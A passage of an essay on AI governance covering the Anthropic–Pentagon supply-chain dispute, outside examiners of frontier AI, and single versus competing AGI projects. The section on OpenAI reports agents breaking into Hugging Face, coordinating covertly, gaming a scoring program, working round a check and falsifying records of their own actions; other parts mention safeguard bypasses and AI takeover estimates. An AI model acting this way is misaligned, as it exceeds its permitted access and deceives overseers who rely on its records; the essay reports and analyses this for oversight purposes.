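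Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Department had other suppliers who would never have a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was a necessity. Carrying out the second would also have ended the separation that Weber valued, because a company that has to supply whatever the state demands is, for that purpose, a department of the state.

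On 26 February Amodei publicly accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Department and some other agencies six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. Hegseth then accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He barred every military contractor from any commercial dealings with the company, even on non-military business.

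### Two statutes and two courts

On 3 March Hegseth signed two designations under different statutes. The first statute covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. Anthropic challenged the first designation before Lin in San Francisco and the second in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

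Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended the first designation and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online. The Department could still stop buying Claude and switch to other suppliers by lawful means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with a court's interference in military purchasing during a war. The United States was by then fighting Iran.

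Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. The government's whole rationale came from a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic's technical staff testified that the company had no means of doing so, and that the Department tested each model before using it. The government offered no evidence to rebut this testimony and argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal.

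She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a proper hearing. She also found that Hegseth had broken the statute he relied on, but she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The case resembled the inquiries that Weber wanted parliaments to hold, because officials had to produce their file and a private company had enough expertise to show the errors in it. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that a senior official reaffirmed the blacklist a few days later, although the administration was not united about the company.

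The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on 25 September, by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer some researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and on Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would break its terms. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that the model might fail to cooperate in combat, and held that this second law required no bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law to require one. Lin had given similar evidence little weight. The refusals involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had dealt with them. Amodei had also told the Department, before any designation, that he had no objection to the operation that one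 of his executives had asked about.

At the May hearing, covered in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Government lawyers conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models. Unpredictability may justify caution with every AI system, but it can't explain why the Department excluded only Anthropic's.

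The courts disagreed most sharply about why Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Lin pointed out that Anthropic had kept the same two limits for two years without anybody calling it a risk, and that Hegseth first threatened the designation after the quarrel reached the newspapers. The D.C. Circuit's majority concluded that he acted because the negotiations had failed, and found "no causal connection" with Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority, since he demanded agreement to a contract clause, not silence. But the wording of the posts and the breadth of the ban support Lin. Perhaps Anthropic's refusal started the quarrel and its public criticism made the punishment harsher.

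The majority's version should worry suppliers more in one respect. The Constitution protects a company that criticises the government, but under the majority's reasoning, a company that only declines a contract clause, without saying anything in public, can still be put on the list.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Since 2018 the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive, and Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects it to take this case too. Until it decides,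 Lin's injunction blocks one designation while the other remains in force.

Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks, including his complaint that the company's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Lin, however, found that Anthropic had held out over only two uses in the negotiations.

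### Who should decide how an army uses AI

The government's strongest argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the army but not the head of a software company. An army that bought AI from five suppliers might also have to work under five lists of forbidden uses, each of which could change when its contract was renewed. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for military operations.

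An earlier refusal by SpaceX is a useful comparison for people who admire Anthropic's. In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to switch on its Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea for a drone attack on Russian warships. Elon Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made his company complicit in a major act of war. Whatever the merits of his decision, one businessman made it during a war, and Ukraine had no comparable service to use instead. That is much closer to ruling than what Anthropic did, because Anthropic stated its limits in a contract in advance and could not switch anything off, and the Department had other suppliers.

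Michael claimed that Anthropic wanted something more like Musk's position. He said its leaders told officials at a meeting in December 2025 to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to either limit. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms. An exception would have loosened the terms, but an officer would have had to ask a company's permission during an emergency. A fixed rule is better in this respect, because the army knows beforehand what it can't rely on and can buy another system or ask Congress to change the law.

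Anthropic's case rests on the freedom to refuse a sale. Thayer grants that "a company may criticize the government and decline its business". Amodei accepted that the Department could choose another supplier and offered several times to help with the change. Both sides' stated principles therefore allowed the Department simply to cancel the contract and buy from somebody else. This would have left military decisions with the elected government, and Anthropic would have lost only the Department's business.

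Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings went much further. Lin compared it to a secondary boycott, in which someone punishes a company by threatening its business partners. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences, and the company estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A government that buys from nearly every large firm can use its contracts to frighten companies it has no legal power to command. The surviving designation is narrower because it concerns work for the Department, but its reasoning could apply to many other suppliers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a transport contractor that won't send staff into a war zone without enough protection would count as a supply-chain risk.

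The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supported Anthropic in court but argued that Congress should protect Americans' privacy by statute, so that it would not depend on a few executives standing firm. Executives leave, shareholders want revenue, and a company can rewrite its terms. Anthropic's limit also applied only to its own models and did nothing for foreigners. A statute would cover every supplier and any system the government built itself. Burke had similarly concluded that the people of Bengal needed Parliament to control the Company and could not rely on better directors.

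Relying on statutes also has weaknesses. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never passed it. Even a good statute works only if someone notices when officials break it, and surveillance programmes are usually secret. Company lawyers may see an unusual request years before Congress hears of it. By refusing, a company can bring the question to legislators' attention before it is settled, although a refusal is a poor permanent substitute for their decision.

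### What the refusal prevented

Anthropic's refusal probably prevented very little directly. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of the break. The company said the agreement respected the same two limits, but the agreement allowed use for all lawful purposes and relied heavily on existing law and the Department's own policies. In an internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge of a rival, but the Department can loosen a limit that depends on its own policies.

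The Department also began removing Claude from its systems, with a deadline of 30 September for ending its work with Anthropic. According to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker, the Department had used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed. No public evidence shows that it planned to use Claude for either forbidden purpose, or that it has since used another company's model for one. Much of this work is classified, however, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that it did neither.

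American telephone companies offer a precedent. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency asked for customers' call records without a court order. Qwest, a regional company, refused. The agency obtained records from other companies, so the refusal protected Qwest's customers and hardly anyone else. Qwest's former chief executive later claimed that the government had withdrawn contracts in retaliation, but he made the claim while defending himself against insider trading charges, and a jury convicted him.

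If every leading AI company had kept the two limits, their refusal would have prevented much more, because the Department would have had to persuade Congress, use the Defense Production Act or build its own model. But a handful of companies that together decided what the army could do would look rather like the monopoly that Burke attacked. They could also block a policy that voters had chosen and were entitled to choose. A company's veto therefore becomes more effective, but also harder to justify, as the government's alternatives disappear.

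Anthropic made the dispute public, which Qwest had not managed at the time. Voters learned what the Department was asking for before it had the clause in every contract, and officials had to defend their reasons before a judge. The docket lists briefs from many groups with no share in the contract, including retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, technology trade associations and the Cato Institute. Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in a personal capacity, though their employers competed with it for government work. Tocqueville had looked to associations for this kind of help against a government.

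Not every supplier could afford to do the same. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, and it could pay for two lawsuits while it waited. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and a small contractor with one large military customer would probably have signed the clause. The richest companies are the best able to refuse a government, but their own power also most needs watching.

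## Outside experts who examine frontier AI

Only people who understand what a powerful AI company builds can monitor it. Mill wanted critics as able as the officials they judged. Critics of a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models of its day, also need access to its models and records, protection from punishment for what they report, and an audience that can act on their findings.

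### Where the experts work

Mill imagined a country whose government had hired nearly everyone able to judge it, but in AI, companies do most of the hiring. Of the people who finished AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2024, 62.75 per cent went into industry, 31.59 per cent into universities and fewer than 5 per cent into government, according to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute. In "The growing influence of industry in AI research" (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson put industry's share in 2004 at about a fifth.

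The drift towards industry may have stopped. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of new AI doctorates rose by 22 per cent between 2022 and 2024, industry's share stayed flat, and all of the growth went to universities. The last two claims don't quite fit together, because if industry kept the same share of a growing total, it also hired more people. Still, both suggest that universities have stopped losing ground.

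Outside groups that examine frontier AI can't match what the companies pay. In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. Offers of that size are rare, but this one was more than three times the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR, the best-known non-profit that tests AI systems, raised for its whole organisation in six months of 2026 (METR, 2026).

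Universities also lack computing power, most of which a few firms control, so a professor who doubts a company's claim usually can't build a comparable model to check it. The United Nations University (UNU) says that companies produced over 90 per cent of the notable models of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing basic facts about how they trained some of their largest systems. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sits on the steering committee for Stanford HAI's index, so even the public statistics have a link to the industry. Nothing suggests that he influenced the figures, and most of the committee are academics.

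AI researchers can at least choose between competing employers, which Mill's officials could not do. But the government is now one of the outsiders, and to regulate AI companies it has to hire from the few experts who will accept lower pay.

### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises. METR published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

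OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Many had been given a task that was unintentionally impossible. They tried to get the automatic scoring program to pass them anyway, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. They also worked hard to get round a second check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put in place. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. These falsifications were small experiments, but they are worrying for outside examiners because transcripts are their main evidence.

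OpenAI controlled what METR could see. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the break-in, so many were bound to come from agents that had taken part. After METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. METR then expanded and revised its account considerably. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but METR could not have required it to provide the extra transcripts. METR also could not query the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down, even for its own researchers.

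The agreed questions mostly concerned what the agents did and how they reasoned. In July METR had argued that a full investigation should also trace such behaviour to its origin in training and assess whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that this could take weeks or months. OpenAI's terms left out both questions, along with whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, so the public learned a good deal about the attack but much less about whether it could happen again.

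OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had over a hundred. METR says that, apart from cuts it marks in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

METR's own caution may have mattered as much as OpenAI's cuts. METR wrote that it was aware while drafting that it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of its decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. An examiner who depends on invitations will have this problem even when the company behaves well.

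### A government examiner

The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute in 2023 and funds it, so the institute does not depend on money from the companies whose systems it tests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute wrote that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested, though some newer safeguards took its experts much longer to defeat.

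In the summer of 2026 the institute published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents during cyber testing. METR cites the report when noting that other companies' agents had also set up improvised message boards. METR worked from records that OpenAI provided, while the institute's evidence came from separate tests. Together, the two sets of evidence make it harder to blame what happened at OpenAI on one company's mistakes.

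The institute still needs the companies' cooperation, because no British law requires an American developer to submit a model before release. The government, which funds the institute, also wants other things from these companies. In February 2025, on the day it changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security", the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. There is no sign that this softened any of the institute's findings, but a government that hopes for a company's help and investment has a reason to avoid embarrassing it.

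### Employees who object

People inside the companies have the ability and access that outsiders lack. By late July 2026 many of them had signed a public statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. A copy of the list saved on 28 July has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Nearly a quarter of all signatories (267) signed anonymously. With so many withholding their names, some are probably worried about their jobs or reputations, though others may simply dislike publicity.

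A company can dismiss one employee much more easily than 533, so a joint statement gives its signatories some of the protection that Tocqueville saw in associations. A thousand people from rival companies can agree on a general judgement in such a statement, but they can't use it to publish the facts about any one company's models that would let outsiders test that judgement. Some signatories were senior figures, such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, so the statement was not simply a protest by staff against their managers.

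In September Jacob Coxon, acting alone rather than with a group, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had earlier worked at OpenAI, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace* quotes his claim that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anthropic answered that it had always been open about the risks and that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

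Coxon had worked at two leading developers, which hardly any outside examiner has done, and he quickly found an audience. But the passages that newspapers quoted give his verdict on the companies without any document or test result to support it. Readers who have never worked at either company have to decide whether to trust Coxon or Anthropic. He can also resign only once, and his knowledge of the companies will quickly go out of date.

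Speaking out can also cost employees money. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it. But according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. An employee who owns such shares has a financial reason to keep quiet even if no contract requires it.

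### Evaluators with company laptops

Three days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei (2026) proposed a more lasting arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei wanted companies, and eventually countries, to slow AI's improvement together, and none of them could rely on another's promise to do so without a way to check it. He cited METR's account of the Hugging Face attack among his reasons. He committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators immediately, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

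The companies found it harder to agree on what evaluators could publish. Amodei had promised evaluators freedom from editorial control, and OpenAI had endorsed their editorial independence. But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over publication, according to two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and one proposal was to have company staff watch them at work. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, but confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports from evaluators who were new to its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

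On 15 October Anthropic announced terms for METR close to those Amodei had promised. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models as off limits. Anthropic can require narrowly defined cuts to METR's reports but can't veto its findings. If METR thinks a cut is unjustified, it can say so in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

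Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. This may be a sensible way to build trust, but it also lets the company reward an evaluator whose first report it likes.

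Anthropic chooses its examiners and decides what to do about their findings. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that, as a safeguard, evaluators may not own Anthropic's shares or depend on the company financially or operationally. METR took no fee for its work at OpenAI, but it accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. American bank examiners work for public agencies that can demand records and order a bank to change its conduct, but generally must keep their findings secret. METR can publish but can't order Anthropic to do anything, so its influence depends on how customers, investors and legislators react.

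The banking precedent also shows that examiners can lose their independence when they work alongside the people they examine. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor of finance at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. He reported in 2009 that its staff were often too deferential to the banks. One of them told him that he had seen "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting the job.

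Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects the METR team to spend most of its time just keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. He argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the bank comparison "works against them here", because large banks get bigger teams of examiners and the members rotate. Rotation would also help with the problem Beim found, since it gives examiners less time to become friends with the staff.

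### Voluntary promises and compulsory audits

At the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that ignored a bad finding or never hired an auditor would break no law, although it might embarrass itself in front of a president whose favour it wants, and its competitors could point to the broken promise.

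State laws could make outside scrutiny more dependable. California has chosen a registry of auditors, which should help to prevent developers from hiring a friendly consultant and calling the result an audit. But a registry alone doesn't make anyone hire an auditor. Illinois will make audits compulsory, though not until 2028. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, the first compulsory audits in Illinois will come too late for that danger.

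Requiring audits may also achieve little if the company chooses and pays the auditor. In "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013), Esther Duflo and three co-authors describe an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories had to have pollution audits, but they hired and paid their own auditors, who regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For about half the factories, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

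A state could assign AI auditors in the same way and pay them from a levy on developers. Their work would be harder to recheck than a chimney measurement, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a company might lose control of its models. Random assignment would also work badly if only two or three organisations could do the job. But a central fund would still keep auditors from depending on the developer for payment.

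Another proposal is to compel cooperation only after something has gone wrong. A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of METR's report called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive". He wanted companies to give investigators the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American air crash, by law if necessary. The board can subpoena evidence. It uses engineers from the manufacturer because they know the aircraft best, but it keeps them out of the analysis and decides the probable cause itself. Such an arrangement could have let METR ask why OpenAI's agents behaved as they did. The investigation would still come after the damage, which is a serious drawback if the damage could be catastrophic.

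In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei proposed stronger powers to act before AI systems are released, based on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test new models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a government agency could block or withdraw a model if it posed an unacceptable risk.

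The aviation regulator is an awkward model, because it has had trouble finding enough experts. It let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, and a committee of the House of Representatives later criticised the delegation. An AI agency that recruited as few specialists as governments now do might rely on developers in the same way.

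In November, Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He included them, along with testing and auditing, among five principles for legislation. Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei regards the five as a minimum and opposes a broad federal ban on state AI laws. Such a ban could cancel Illinois's audits before the first one took place.

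Mowshowitz also thinks the highest standard Anthropic has set for the industry is still "woefully inadequate". If he is right, even an honest and skilful auditor might accomplish little by checking whether a company kept its own rules, and the law would also have to specify who writes them.

### Experts who think alike

The people who examine frontier AI often come from the same small circle as those who build it. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Christiano, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Such people know where to look for problems, but they may also share the developers' beliefs, for example that somebody will soon build superintelligence whatever anyone decides, and that the only question is how to build it carefully. They are probably better at noticing a deceptive model than at noticing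 that a company has gained too much influence over a government.

A company could reduce this problem by admitting examiners from other fields, including people who oppose its whole enterprise. Publication also helps. METR described the limits of its investigation in detail, which allowed readers to criticise them. Shared beliefs don't make a finding false, and they matter less when examiners count messages than when they judge whether a risk is acceptable.

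Judgements of that second kind raise a different objection, that experts may make decisions that belong to voters. Knowing how often a model misbehaves does not qualify anyone to decide how much danger is worth accepting in exchange for new medicines. An evaluator who can only report leaves that decision to others, but an agency that can block a model would be making it. The legislature should therefore set the acceptable level of risk and keep the power to change it. For now, though, the companies mostly make this decision. Voters who want to take it from them will need to know what the models do, and without outside examiners they would have to rely on the companies' accounts.

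### When the examiner uses the company's AI

METR's researchers had more than a thousand very long transcripts and only six days, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI raised their text-processing limit tenfold and switched off filters that had been blocking the work. Copies of the model had taken part in the incident. METR found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no specific lie but was not confident that its researchers would have noticed one. They checked what they could by hand, but the model had produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

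METR replies that it could not have done a similar investigation in the time without AI. It could have paid for the model itself, since $400,000 is less than 1 per cent of the $71 million it had raised. But only OpenAI could let it run the model without filters. Using another company's model would have avoided asking OpenAI's model to judge copies of itself, but OpenAI would have had to let confidential transcripts go to a competitor. A model with open weights, which METR could run on its own computers, would avoid both problems if it were good enough for the work.

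Outside experts may also be falling behind the companies they examine. In October Anthropic (2026) reported that it had compared an automated testing system with outside researchers who had competed for rewards by finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons safeguards. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days, while people had taken weeks or months. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own system, but if it is accurate, outsiders without AI of similar quality are already less able than Anthropic to find such weaknesses.

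Rival developers have AI of similar quality. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* describes later talks about doing so again. Each has the staff and computers to examine the other's models, and neither needs the other's money. But each would benefit from finding faults that only its competitor has, and both might prefer to say little about a fault they share.

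## One AI project, several, or open access

OpenAI and Anthropic can test each other's models only because they are separate companies. Some people who fear advanced AI want to merge such companies into one project, because they think that competition makes developers careless and that the most capable systems are too dangerous for several organisations to hold. Others want rival developers to remain so that none can dominate the rest, and a third group wants anybody to be able to run a capable model at home.

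The three proposals lead to different answers to the same questions:

| | One project | Several competing projects | Open access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could dominate? | Whoever controls the project | A developer far ahead of the others, or a government that controls them all | Whoever owns the most computers, or a strongman who offers protection from attackers |
| Who could misuse AI? | Insiders, and anyone who steals the model | Insiders, thieves and customers of every project | Anyone with suitable computers |
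| Who could enforce safety? | The project and the government behind it | Governments, with rivals as witnesses | Courts after the harm, or whoever controls the supply of chips |
| Who could correct a mistake? | Mostly the people who made it | A rival that did something different | Many people, though nobody could recall a bad model |

### The case for one project

The argument for merging AI projects usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as people. If several companies are close to building AGI, one that spends six extra months on safety tests may lose the market to one that doesn't, so even careful managers have a reason to hurry. A single project could stop and test without first checking whether rivals were keeping a promise to slow down.

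Merging projects might also make theft less likely. A trained model is a set of files that a thief can copy. If a thief has a 5 per cent chance each year of stealing the model from any one project, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft among five projects is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. The same calculation applies if each project has a 5 per cent chance of building a system that escapes its control. In practice the projects would share many methods and mistakes, which would lower the combined risk, but racing might push each project's risk above 5 per cent.

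A project run by one government would alarm the others, so some writers want governments to build AGI together. Forethought examines this idea in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). One note in the series, *AGI and World Government*, raises the possibility that if AI improved quickly enough after the first project succeeded, that project would become a world government in practice. The project's voting rules would then matter more than most countries' constitutions.

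In a Forethought podcast, Rose Hadshar discusses modelling an AGI project on Intelsat, which would mean treating AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon. A group of governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites, with votes in proportion to investment. The United States began with about 61 per cent, but important decisions also needed some of its partners' votes. It could therefore block a measure but not pass one alone, which in Montesquieu's terms is the power to reject without the power to resolve. Such voting rules would restrain an AI project less well if all its computers and engineers were in one country, because that country's government could seize them after losing a vote.

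### Bostrom's black ball

Theft and haste would matter less if AI could do only limited damage. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, and some grey, for those with mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

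Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Governments could not keep the method secret for long or collect all the glass in the world. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment, which in a world of eight billion people means more than 8,000 potential bombers. He suggests that making people kinder, even if it halved the number of potential bombers, might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because one attacker may be enough.

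The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have widely varied motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting more than a decade.

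Bostrom concludes that a general defence would need extremely effective policing within states and strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while software checks for dangerous behaviour. He calculates that the tags would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output. The system might have to exist before the danger appeared, because there could be only hours or days of warning. He considers building it in advance and leaving most of it unused. But people plotting an AI-enabled coup would want a system that was already able to watch everybody.

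Bostrom admits much of this. He warns that a world government could become a "single point of failure", because a bad regime that captured it might never let anyone try an alternative. He also treats the hypothesis as an open question. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that critics often overlook the conditions Bostrom attaches to his case for mass surveillance.

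Bostrom's reasoning is a reason to keep particular abilities, such as designing a deadly virus, away from the public. It is a weaker argument for a single AI project than it may seem, because it does not follow that one organisation should develop every AI system that helps people write contracts or read scans. For DNA synthesis, he suggests that a small number of closely monitored providers could offer the service, so nobody else needs to own the machines. If that is safe, several firms might also be able to supply AI safely.

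### Hadshar and Davidson on merging the Western projects

Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they present as a rough research note. They conclude, with a great deal of uncertainty, that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

They agree that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Regulation could also slow the companies down, and teams inside one project might still compete. Rivals sometimes compete on safety, by examining each other's systems or selling reliable products to customers who can tell the difference.

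The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling American computers could lengthen the American lead and give the project time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the model or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A large merged project could also be slower and less inventive. Politicians who had created it to beat China would find it difficult to ask for a pause afterwards.

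Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. A merger would remove the people best able to expose wrongdoing, because the engineers who understand a frontier model and gain from revealing its faults mostly work for competitors. A company with rivals also has to sell its good systems or lose customers, whereas a monopoly could keep those systems for itself. And one project would work more closely with the government than several could, if only because the president's time is limited.

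A lawmaker could try to write these protections into the merged project's charter, for example by requiring it to supply private companies and forbidding it to fund politicians. Hadshar and Davidson object that such rules would be easier to reverse than competition. A company that stops serving its customers may go bankrupt, but a monopoly that breaks its charter suffers only if somebody can enforce the charter. Madison made the same objection to written limits that no rival had a reason to defend.

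Their judgement depends partly on how likely they think AI systems are to seize power for themselves. They put the chance of catastrophe from this cause below 10 per cent. Christiano put it at roughly 50 per cent in a headlong race. Someone closer to his estimate could accept most of their reasoning about power and still want a merger, if she thought it would slow the race.

The market might produce a monopoly even without a merger, because frontier models are so expensive to build. Hadshar and Davidson reply that several projects can survive if revenue is large enough. If each firm spends $100 billion on training and the market is worth $250 billion, two equal firms would each take $125 billion and make a profit. At $150 billion, both would lose money. This example assumes that competition doesn't lower prices, but two firms would probably undercut each other, so the market would have to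 be larger than this calculation suggests.

### Buterin's defensive technology and open weights

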